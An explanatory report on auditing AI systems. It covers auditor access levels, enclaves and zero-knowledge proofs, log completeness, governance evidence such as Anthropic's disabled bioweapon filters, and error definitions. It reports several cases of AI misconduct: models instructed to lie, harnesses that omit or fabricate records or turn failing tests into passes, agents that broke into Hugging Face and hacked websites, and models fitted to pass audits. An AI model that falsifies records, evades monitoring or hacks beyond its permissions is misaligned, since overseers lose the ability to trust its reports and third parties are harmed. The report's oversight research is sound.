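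| Lie detection | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Whether a reply is a lie | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The results are presented as level curves, which join combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, much as contour lines on a map join places of equal height. On a chart with access on one axis and queries on the other, a curve running from "little access, many queries" to "more access, few queries" means that an auditor can exchange one resource for the other without making the audit worse. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit. A regulator could use such a chart in negotiation, for example by accepting a developer's refusal to reveal internal signals in return for many more queries.

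#### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap in the first task is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to have a wide range of these gaps, using synthetic data with five input features.

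More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 here. Going from the fewest queries to the most reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see, and the number of outputs limits the estimate. The result for computing power may depend more on the experiment's design, because the probe had to learn how to estimate the gap. A human auditor could subtract one average from another, which takes almost no computing power.

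#### Detecting manipulated responses

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query about one case and returns the model's response to another. A lender might do this to pass a discrimination test. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to notice by choosing a similar case for which the model reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

Each probe was scored by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, probes stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained traces of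 the case the developer had actually fed in. The layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly once the probe had access to internal signals, and larger probes seldom helped.

Access was therefore decisive, but detection was still unreliable, since the average gains add up to an AUROC of roughly 0.7 with full access. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, because it handed over the genuine internal signals from the substituted case. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing several layers of plausible signals would be harder than changing one output, but that catching a developer who managed it would take a sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

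#### Detecting lies

The third task used recorded conversations from Liars' Bench, a public dataset that labels each reply from a language model as honest or a lie. In the conversations used for training, a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether some statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered the same question correctly when it was not told to. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

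Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More conversations could replace most of this access, but not quite all. Probes with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers reached 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. Probes with both 3,000 conversations and one layer reached 0.98. With all 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

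Results differed widely between the four models, which the averages don't show. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. On a model from the French company Mistral, they scored 0.78 from the reply text, and full access added 0.21. Access to deeper layers kept improving scores on the Mistral model, and extra conversations could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

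Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie that had not appeared in training. In one, a model denies knowing something after the user reveals a harmful purpose. In another, it contradicts its own established description of itself. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. For a third kind, in which a model under pressure to avoid harm gives a different answer from its usual one, probes did best with word probabilities and slightly worse with access to hidden layers. With 3,000 training conversations, their scores on two of the models fell to roughly chance. Beyond about 560 training conversations, adding more tended to worsen performance on unfamiliar lies.

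The likely reason is that the probes had overfitted to one situation. Hidden layers contain a lot of information, perhaps including a trace of the instruction to lie. That trace would not help a probe detect a lie that nobody had requested. A lie detector's score of 0.99 may therefore be weak evidence that it can detect the lies that matter in practice.

#### Limits of simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues could run these experiments because they knew every correct answer, which a reviewer of a real product seldom does. They intend the method for researchers who want to inform rules on access in advance. The scores are minimums, since a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. But the level curves may overstate what a real reviewer could achieve, because they use the best of 64 runs, selected by performance on the test cases, and a real reviewer could not know which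 run was best.

The first two tasks involve tiny classifiers and synthetic data. The third uses large models but only one kind of audit, with conversations from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues tested access only to outputs and hidden layers. They did not test access to fine-tuning, training data, documents or logs, which are much of what Casper and colleagues want auditors to have, so the diminishing returns in lie detection are no argument against granting those. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment that supports broader access. In an auditing game, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

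Even so, the experiments suggest that a rule specifying only the level of access leaves out resources that can matter as much. Goyal and colleagues recommend setting access, queries and computing power together for each purpose of an audit.

### Testing a system without taking possession of it

Developers object to deeper access largely because a reviewer could leak what they see. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise use them to prepare the model. Several arrangements are designed to protect the developer, the reviewer or both.

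#### Reading on site

On-site review, in which a reviewer works on the developer's machines and leaves without copies, can allow full white-box and outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, as a precedent. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site review, but they consider compulsory international inspections unfeasible for now because no global body has the authority and governments would fear espionage. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

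A stakeholder who wasn't at an on-site visit has to trust the reviewer's account, and the reviewer has to trust that the firm has shown the right model and the complete files. Being on site also guarantees little access. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, but they had less than black-box access to the main model involved because they could not query it.

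A reviewer can work remotely by sending analysis programs to the developer, which runs them on the model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the reviewer can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. The reviewer might first write and debug the programs on a mock model. The developer has to check what it sends back, because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the model. The reviewer has to trust the developer to run the programs unaltered and on the right model.

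#### Secure computing environments

A secure enclave removes some of that trust. It is a sealed area within a computer, protected by the hardware, whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a review in an enclave could work:

1. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies this software.
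2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a score.
4. It publishes the score with a second attestation, which contains digital fingerprints of the model and the test.

The second attestation shows that a particular test, run on a particular model, produced that score. Neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. A user can later receive an attestation that a reply came from the model with that fingerprint.

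In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. A few months later Schnabl and colleagues ran one with eight billion, though they had to compress it. Their prototype produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents. Most of that overhead came from running the model on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues estimated that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

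Google has since tried the approach on a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the work, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the tests with unreleased questions. OpenMined's earlier trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The new pilot kept the developer from seeing the test in advance. The evaluators still could not inspect the model's internals, so the pilot could support claims about outputs but not claims that require white-box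 access.

Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports a cheap attack that defeated the latest protections from three chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the core of the operating system. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre always has. In the Gemini pilot the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing not to tamper with the machines. Nothing suggests that Google interfered, but a reviewer who needs to guard against a dishonest developer should ask for a machine in another organisation's building. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that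 this makes leaks more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model and the test.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer first publishes a commitment, a coded value that ties it to one model without disclosing the model. It then proves that the committed model reaches, say, 99% accuracy on the auditor's data. Later it can attach to each decision a proof that the same model made it. Checking these proofs doesn't require trusting the insurer or a chipmaker, because a proof of a false statement would fail the mathematical check.

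However, the proof covers only the data in the test. In many published schemes, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues showed how to exploit this by constructing training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit with a valid proof but fails elsewhere. One of their models could get over 99% of the audit data right and less than 30% of new examples of the same kind. Of the nine recent schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable. They propose making the company commit to its model first, then testing it on fresh data that is independent of the model and its training. An auditor who reuses the same questions after the company has learned many of them loses this protection.

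*FairZK* (2025) bounds a model's unfairness without using test data. It calculates the bound from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs, then proves that the calculation was done correctly. The stakeholder must still accept that the aggregates describe the people the model will be used on, and that the measure reflects the kind of fairness at issue.

Speed is another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues say that proofs of a model's outputs are orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves, and Tlaie and Farrell doubted in 2025 that the methods were ready for the largest language models. They thought homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, was even further from practical use with such models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sensibly treats proofs as one piece of evidence within an auditor's wider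 assessment. That matters especially for governance claims, because a proof about a firm's log has the same gaps as the log.

### Why a report must disclose the reviewer's access

Suppose two reviewers report finding no sign of deception in a model. One sent it 50 questions through a public website, while the other studied its weights and training data for a month. A stakeholder who isn't told about this difference in access can't tell which report deserves more weight. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

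*Audit Cards* provides a template for reporting how an audit was done, including what access the auditors had. The card has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the process was protected from conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. In each part, the auditors also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The part on access and resources covers whether the auditors had black-box or white-box access, whether they tested the model with its safeguards on or off, and how much computing power, time and money they had.

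Only seven of the 20 evaluation reports in the paper's sample, all on leading models and published between 2023 and 2025, specified the auditors' access or resources. Only two of 21 laws, policies and other governance frameworks called for this information. The time auditors are given may deserve more attention than it gets, because experts interviewed for the paper described a tension between careful evaluation and companies' wish to release models quickly. If a report omits the dates, readers can't tell how that tension was resolved.

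The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that even "grey-box" is too vague. Word probabilities and a single hidden layer both count as grey-box access, yet access to the layer made a large difference to lie detection. A useful report would name the signals the reviewer saw, the number of queries and the computing power used. It should also list any access the reviewer requested and the operator refused. If the operator wouldn't release the mail gateway's delivery log, for example, a reader needs to know that before relying on a finding about external emails.

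## Testing claims about governance

Without the delivery log, a reviewer could still read the firm's policy on approving emails, hear staff describe the approval step, and see the agent's settings with an engineer's help. Even if all of this were accurate, it might not show whether a person approved the emails that went out in March.

Auditors would call the approval step a control, a measure meant to prevent or catch a failure. They ask whether a control exists on paper, whether it is well designed, and whether it operated throughout the period. A control can exist on paper but be poorly designed, for example if a firm requires approval for every email but lets the agent record the approvals itself. A well-designed control may also not operate throughout the period, for example if an engineer bypasses the approval server for a week in the middle of March.

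### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence a reviewer obtains limits which of these questions the review can answer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about auditors who work inside an AI company and report to its board. These auditors can use policies and organisation charts to learn what the company intends. They need procedures and system documentation to judge a control's design. To find out whether it works in practice, they need interviews, incident records and, for automated controls, technical evidence such as logs. The table applies similar distinctions to the email agent.

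| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, organisation charts, board minutes | The firm requires approval and has made someone responsible for it | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Procedures and system documentation | How approval should work, and whether there is an obvious way round it | Whether the firm built and runs it that way |
| Interviews and walkthroughs | How staff use the approval step, including any shortcuts | Cases that staff forgot, never saw or would rather not mention |
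| Configuration | What the agent could do on the day of the inspection | What it did, and its settings on other days |
| Run records | Which emails went out, and who approved them | Actions nobody recorded, and what the approver understood |

Documents alone can support a useful but narrow review. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could fine-tune one of its open models to have dangerous capabilities. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from documentation, had no access to the model's weights and ran no tests itself. It could therefore comment on the method, but not on whether OpenAI had carried it out properly. That distinction mattered in the case of Boeing's 737 Max, where the company had documented procedures but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

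Interviews are a good way to find such gaps because people seldom write down the shortcuts they take. But interviews are much weaker evidence that something happened every time. An employee may believe that a colleague approves every email because they have never seen the ones sent without approval.

### A prototype built around interviews

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure for reviewing how a team built and ran a system, and how well the system turned out. The reviewer first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix lists these roles against the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. The reviewer uses the matrix to decide whom to interview about each stage, and an interview protocol supplies questions for each role.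 The reviewer also collects data, source code, models and documentation.

A maturity matrix then turns this evidence into grades. Each stage is divided into topics, and each topic gets two grades, one for the team's process and one for the outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Separate grades let a reviewer record that a careful team produced a poor system. For example, one topic is whether the system fits into the organisation's existing work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing way of working is better in every relevant respect.

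The report template combines these results into one of four overall grades: the reviewer had too little access to judge, the system fails basic expectations, it meets them without evidence of best practice, or it meets best practice. The separate grade for inadequate access is sensible because a firm that withholds its records can't pass, and the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the records contain. But the researchers drew their standards from earlier literature and their own experience, so a high grade partly reflects their view of good practice.

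They tried the procedure on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired. They interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users. The tagging tool's leader said the project came about because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer said nobody had asked for the tool. An end-user of the housing system wanted concrete information about its effects but had no way to get it.

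A log would probably not have revealed any of this. But Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the trial barely tested the part of the procedure that grades outcomes. The interviews also depended on memory. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long before. The researchers did not interview anyone who needed housing.

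They also interviewed six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. The experts watched a ten-minute presentation of the framework, then discussed its gaps and how easy it would be to use. They were well placed to notice missing roles, and some pointed out that a company using another firm's model might need a role for the people who integrate it. They could also judge whether firms would agree to such a review, and one could not imagine any past employer agreeing to one.

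The experts had not used the framework, so their approval can't show that it finds the most important problems, that systems improve afterwards, or that two reviewers would give the same grade. Three of the experts expected errors because reviewers differ in skill or judgement. Kim and colleagues recruited the experts partly through their own professional contacts and describe the evidence as exploratory. They say a proper test of effectiveness would follow organisations over time and compare the framework with other approaches.

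The prototype therefore seems most useful for finding design weaknesses and explaining why a project went wrong. It would be much less useful for checking whether a person approved every email in March, because that check requires run records.

### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues consider their hypothetical firm's claim in five states, A to E, each with different evidence. The firm claims that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with policy P-7. The policy requires a person to have approved a grant covering the recipient and file before each email is sent. The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

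In state A, the reviewer has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. The reviewer should report this broad permission as a design weakness. But the configuration contains no record of any email, so the March claim is undecidable.

State B adds records of an email sent on 4 March. The agent's log refers to a grant, and the authorization server recorded a user approving it at 10:02:11. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later and computed a hash of the attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The recipient and hash match in all three logs, so this email met the policy. The March claim remains undecidable until the reviewer has matched every other delivery to a grant.

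State C concerns an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the authorization server has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the time when someone could have approved the email, the approval P-7 requires did not exist, which contradicts the March claim even if the user meant to send the file.

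In state D, the agent's log names no grant for an email and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so the reviewer would be wrong to report a violation. The finding for this email is undecidable, and the reviewer reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. This gives a firm an incentive to lose a log that would contradict its claim. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when records are missing. A buyer could make the loss of a required log a breach of contract in itself.

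In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, but the March claim covers only emails sent by the agent. Reviewers therefore cannot decide whether the fourth email violates the claim until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

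The press email alone contradicts the March claim. Better records of the other emails would not change that, but they would make a claim about April easier to check. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the agent log a linking identifier for every email and that the gateway record which program sent it. They also recommend that the gateway check for a grant before delivering an email, which would stop unapproved emails as well as detect them.

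### Why the same records must get the same finding

These findings rest on an argument about what a reviewer can distinguish. Suppose the agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both. In another possible history, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, but the claim that a person approved every email is true only in the first.

A reviewer who has only that log must reach the same finding in either case. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it sent two. Zhao and colleagues state the general result as a lemma, a small result used to prove others:

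*If two possible histories leave the same records, and the claim is true in one but false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both.*

A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. A more skilful reviewer cannot do better, because nothing in the records distinguishes the two histories.

Which histories count as possible depends on the assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never invents them. They assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. They also assume that when an independent writer records an approval for a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

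Under these assumptions, a single exception can contradict the claim. Suppose the records establish that the agent sent an email covered by P-7, and a complete log of approval grants contains none for that email. Every history that fits these records includes the email without the required approval, so the claim is false whatever else the agent did that month. The reviewer does not need the missing logs for other emails to reach this conclusion.

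Support is harder because the reviewer must rule out every history that contains a violation. This is impossible if the agent's own records are the only evidence. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another that differs only by an unapproved email the agent did not log. The records are the same in both, but the claim is false in the second, so by the lemma the finding cannot be "supported". The reviewer needs independent evidence that the extra email would have changed, such as the log of a gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. Even that isn't enough if the agent can send documents by another route.

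The argument applies to approvals too. If only the agent recorded an approval, the records could be the same even if nobody gave it. An independent record that omits the recipient has a similar weakness, because the person may have approved sending the file to someone else.

Two of the assumptions need care in practice. In the email example, the firm's identity team supplies the authorization server's log and its IT department supplies the gateway's. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, but a buyer who distrusts the whole firm has no independent record. The finding about the press email also relies on the agent's own log to show that the agent sent it, rather than a person using the same account. The log could not show this if the software running the agent could invent entries.

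### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Operators often present signed logs as evidence of what an agent did. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the entries. In a hash chain, each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain unless they recompute everything after it. An operator can guard against this by giving an outside party a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash.

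These methods can show that a log's entries have not changed (integrity), but not that the log contains every event it should (completeness). If the agent sends an email without logging it, the chain has no broken link, and the signatures and checkpoint remain valid.

Financial auditors check separately that recorded transactions took place and that the books are complete. To test completeness, they start from outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and look for the matching entries. A reviewer of the email agent can do the same with the gateway's log, checking that every email in the agent's log was delivered and that every delivery from the agent appears in the agent's log.

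*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection a hash chain gives in practice. The researchers added a hash chain to the records of aider, a programming harness. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent, carries out its requests to use tools and records the run. They then made aider falsify its records by omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because aider had computed the chain over the false versions.

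The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded messages between the harness and the model, processes started, and files changed on the computer. They compared this ledger with the harness's own record. A message that appeared only in the ledger was an omission, and one that appeared only in the harness's record was a fabrication. This comparison caught all 28.

That was an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. They later set the comparison rules before doing 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes, with no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 changes, but under the exemptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Further exemptions reduced these false alarms to one, but the researchers had written some of those exemptions after reading the records.

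Reading the record carefully was a poor substitute for the ledger. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones as altered. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

A record can also be incomplete without anyone deliberately falsifying it. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model requested several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. This or a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs in one set. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An agent with enough access to that software might alter the transcripts that investigators later read.

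An external ledger works only if it records events at the right place. In one experiment, researchers had a harness change failed software test results to passes before the model saw them. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false results, but its record of processes included the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, a log of messages to and from the email agent's model could show that the model requested to send a file, but the reviewer would need the gateway's log to know whether the file was sent.

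The operator could also rewrite a ledger that it controls. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched exactly. Their experiments covered five harnesses and programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The detection rates may therefore not carry over to an agent that handles email for months, but the weakness of the hash chain doesn't depend on those rates.

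### Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its controls had failed to cover some users for eleven months. The company runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and are meant to block help with making biological weapons. Anthropic had documented and tested this control. Its report on these safeguards listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls, and included results from people who had tried to defeat the classifiers.

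According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's risk report, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting these people, and many of the vendors screened them inadequately.

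The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from logging flagged conversations or sending them for review. A reviewer who tested the classifiers through the public product could have found them working. The log of flagged conversations would not have revealed the gap either, because it would have contained nothing from these platforms whether or not anyone had asked about weapons. A simpler check might have caught the problem by comparing the number of messages the platforms received with the number the classifiers screened.

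Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

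Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Its admission of the gap contradicts any claim that the classifiers screened all use of its models in those months. The evidence that nobody misused the models is weaker, because it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Reading the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged can reveal false alarms but not misses.

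Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, rated the risk as very low without considering the feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that the company has since raised that rating to low. Anthropic also concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes these disclosures but questions whether the company would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Anthropic's models had hacked real websites during an evaluation with unintended internet access, and Zvi points out that the company discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. An outside review of the risk report could test whether the disclosures are complete. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one but had not done so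 when the report appeared.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. Article 14 adds a related requirement that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. As Zhao and colleagues report, both requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. These dates follow an amendment made in July 2026. Whether the email agent would count as high-risk depends on what the firm uses it for.

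Article 12 leaves open which records are kept and who writes them, so a firm might meet the logging duty and still be unable to support its claim about approvals. A log of approvals is also not evidence that the approvers understood the system's limitations or were aware of automation bias, both of which Article 14 covers.

Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. A current draft on AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records. The minimum fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent asked to send an email but not the address, so a reviewer could not use it to check compliance with P-7.

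Zhao and colleagues propose that guidance ask operators to name a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. A second log may create a second store of personal data, so they would have operators keep only the fields needed for the decision rule, and limit who can see them and how long they are kept.

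## Testing claims about output reliability

To measure how often an AI scribe names the wrong drug, a reviewer has to compare a sample of its notes with what the doctor and patient said, because approval logs cannot show this. The result depends on decisions the reviewer makes before reading any notes: what counts as an error, how serious it has to be, which consultations to sample, and what to treat as the correct record.

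### Defining an error

Companies that sell legal research tools have promised freedom from "hallucinations" without agreeing on what the word means. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that one executive at Thomson Reuters appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another at the same company meant answers that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true in a narrow sense if every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

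Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the answer. A correct answer that gives no source for its key points counts as incomplete, and so does a refusal. By this definition the Wilgarten answer is a hallucination, even though the link works.

Reviewers also need to separate serious errors from minor ones. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on questions about renting a home in New South Wales. They listed seven kinds of serious failure in advance, including law from the wrong jurisdiction, an untraceable citation and an unsupported deadline. Adding safeguards cut the share of answers with a serious failure from 20.7% to 5.7%, but accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A buyer comparing only accuracy would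 have thought the two versions almost equally good.

People can disagree about how severe an error is even when they agree on the facts. Stanford University (2026) describes a hospital pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries. One summary did not mention that the patient had completed a nine-day course of antibiotics. A physician rated the omission as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided it posed no risk. Abridge, which makes software for medical notes, classes an unsupported statement as "major" if most clinicians would expect it to damage care or would see a non-trivial chance of substantial harm. A reviewer who applies that definition needs the opinions of several clinicians. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues, 2026) adapts a more formal method for identifying the ways a summary can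 fail and assessing the effects and seriousness of each.

An error rate also applies only to the kind of inputs it was measured on. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives the example of a medical transcription tool that its maker tested on studio-quality audio. In a clinic, the audio will include accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. Testing the tool on a random sample of real consultations from a clinic can show how often it fails there. Testing it on difficult recordings is better for finding failures, but gives the failure rate only for difficult recordings.

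The last choice is the reference, the standard of correctness for each output. For a scribe, it is the consultation. For a legal research tool, it could be the documents the tool retrieved or the law as a whole, and the two can give very different results. Resaro, a testing firm, examined a tool whose answers closely followed the sources it retrieved but which often missed the most relevant sources in its own database. Such a tool would do well when tested against the retrieved documents but badly when tested against the law as a whole.

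Reviewers should make all these choices before seeing the results. Liang and colleagues fixed their prompts and scoring procedure before opening the final set of 300 test questions. Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their questions in advance, so they could not later select the ones that made the products look bad.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Once the reviewer has defined the error rate and set a limit, the claim becomes something a statistical test can address. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. There are two possible presumptions:

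- compliance: the error rate is within the limit
- non-compliance: the error rate is above the limit

Suppose a vendor claims that fewer than one note in 100 names a wrong drug, and a reviewer checks 100 notes without finding one that does. With this result, the product passes if the auditor presumes compliance, because there is no evidence against the claim. It fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance, because a product with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce 100 clean notes 37% of the time, so the result is too weak to overturn the presumption.

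A reviewer who can return three findings avoids this problem by running both tests and calling the claim undecidable if neither test rejects its presumption. But when a regulator needs a yes or a no, the presumption decides the close cases. It also affects how much evidence the vendor supplies. The vendor has a reason to supply enough to prove its case if the auditor presumes non-compliance, but gains nothing by supplying more if the auditor presumes compliance, because more data could only hurt it.

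The auditor must also choose a tolerance, which is the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption, and a decision rule that turns the evidence into a result. Finally, the auditor needs a model, which is a set of assumptions about how the evidence arose. For example, the auditor might assume that the operator chose these 100 notes at random, and if that is false, the calculation means very little.

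#### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is an example of a law whose rules leave these choices open. It bars employers in the city from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's rules require auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using enough historical data to be "statistically significant". Cen and Alur pointed out in 2024 that the rules did not specify the null hypothesis.

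The omission matters because a significant result can only reject a presumption, not confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is unbiased, and it is, no amount of data will produce a significant result confirming that. The result can also depend on the amount of data. Suppose a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. With 20 applicants of each sex, the gap could easily be chance, and an auditor who presumes compliance would report no significant disparity. With 2,000 of each, the same gap would be overwhelming evidence of a disparity. An employer could therefore benefit from supplying data from only a short period, and the rules did not specify how long the period had to be.

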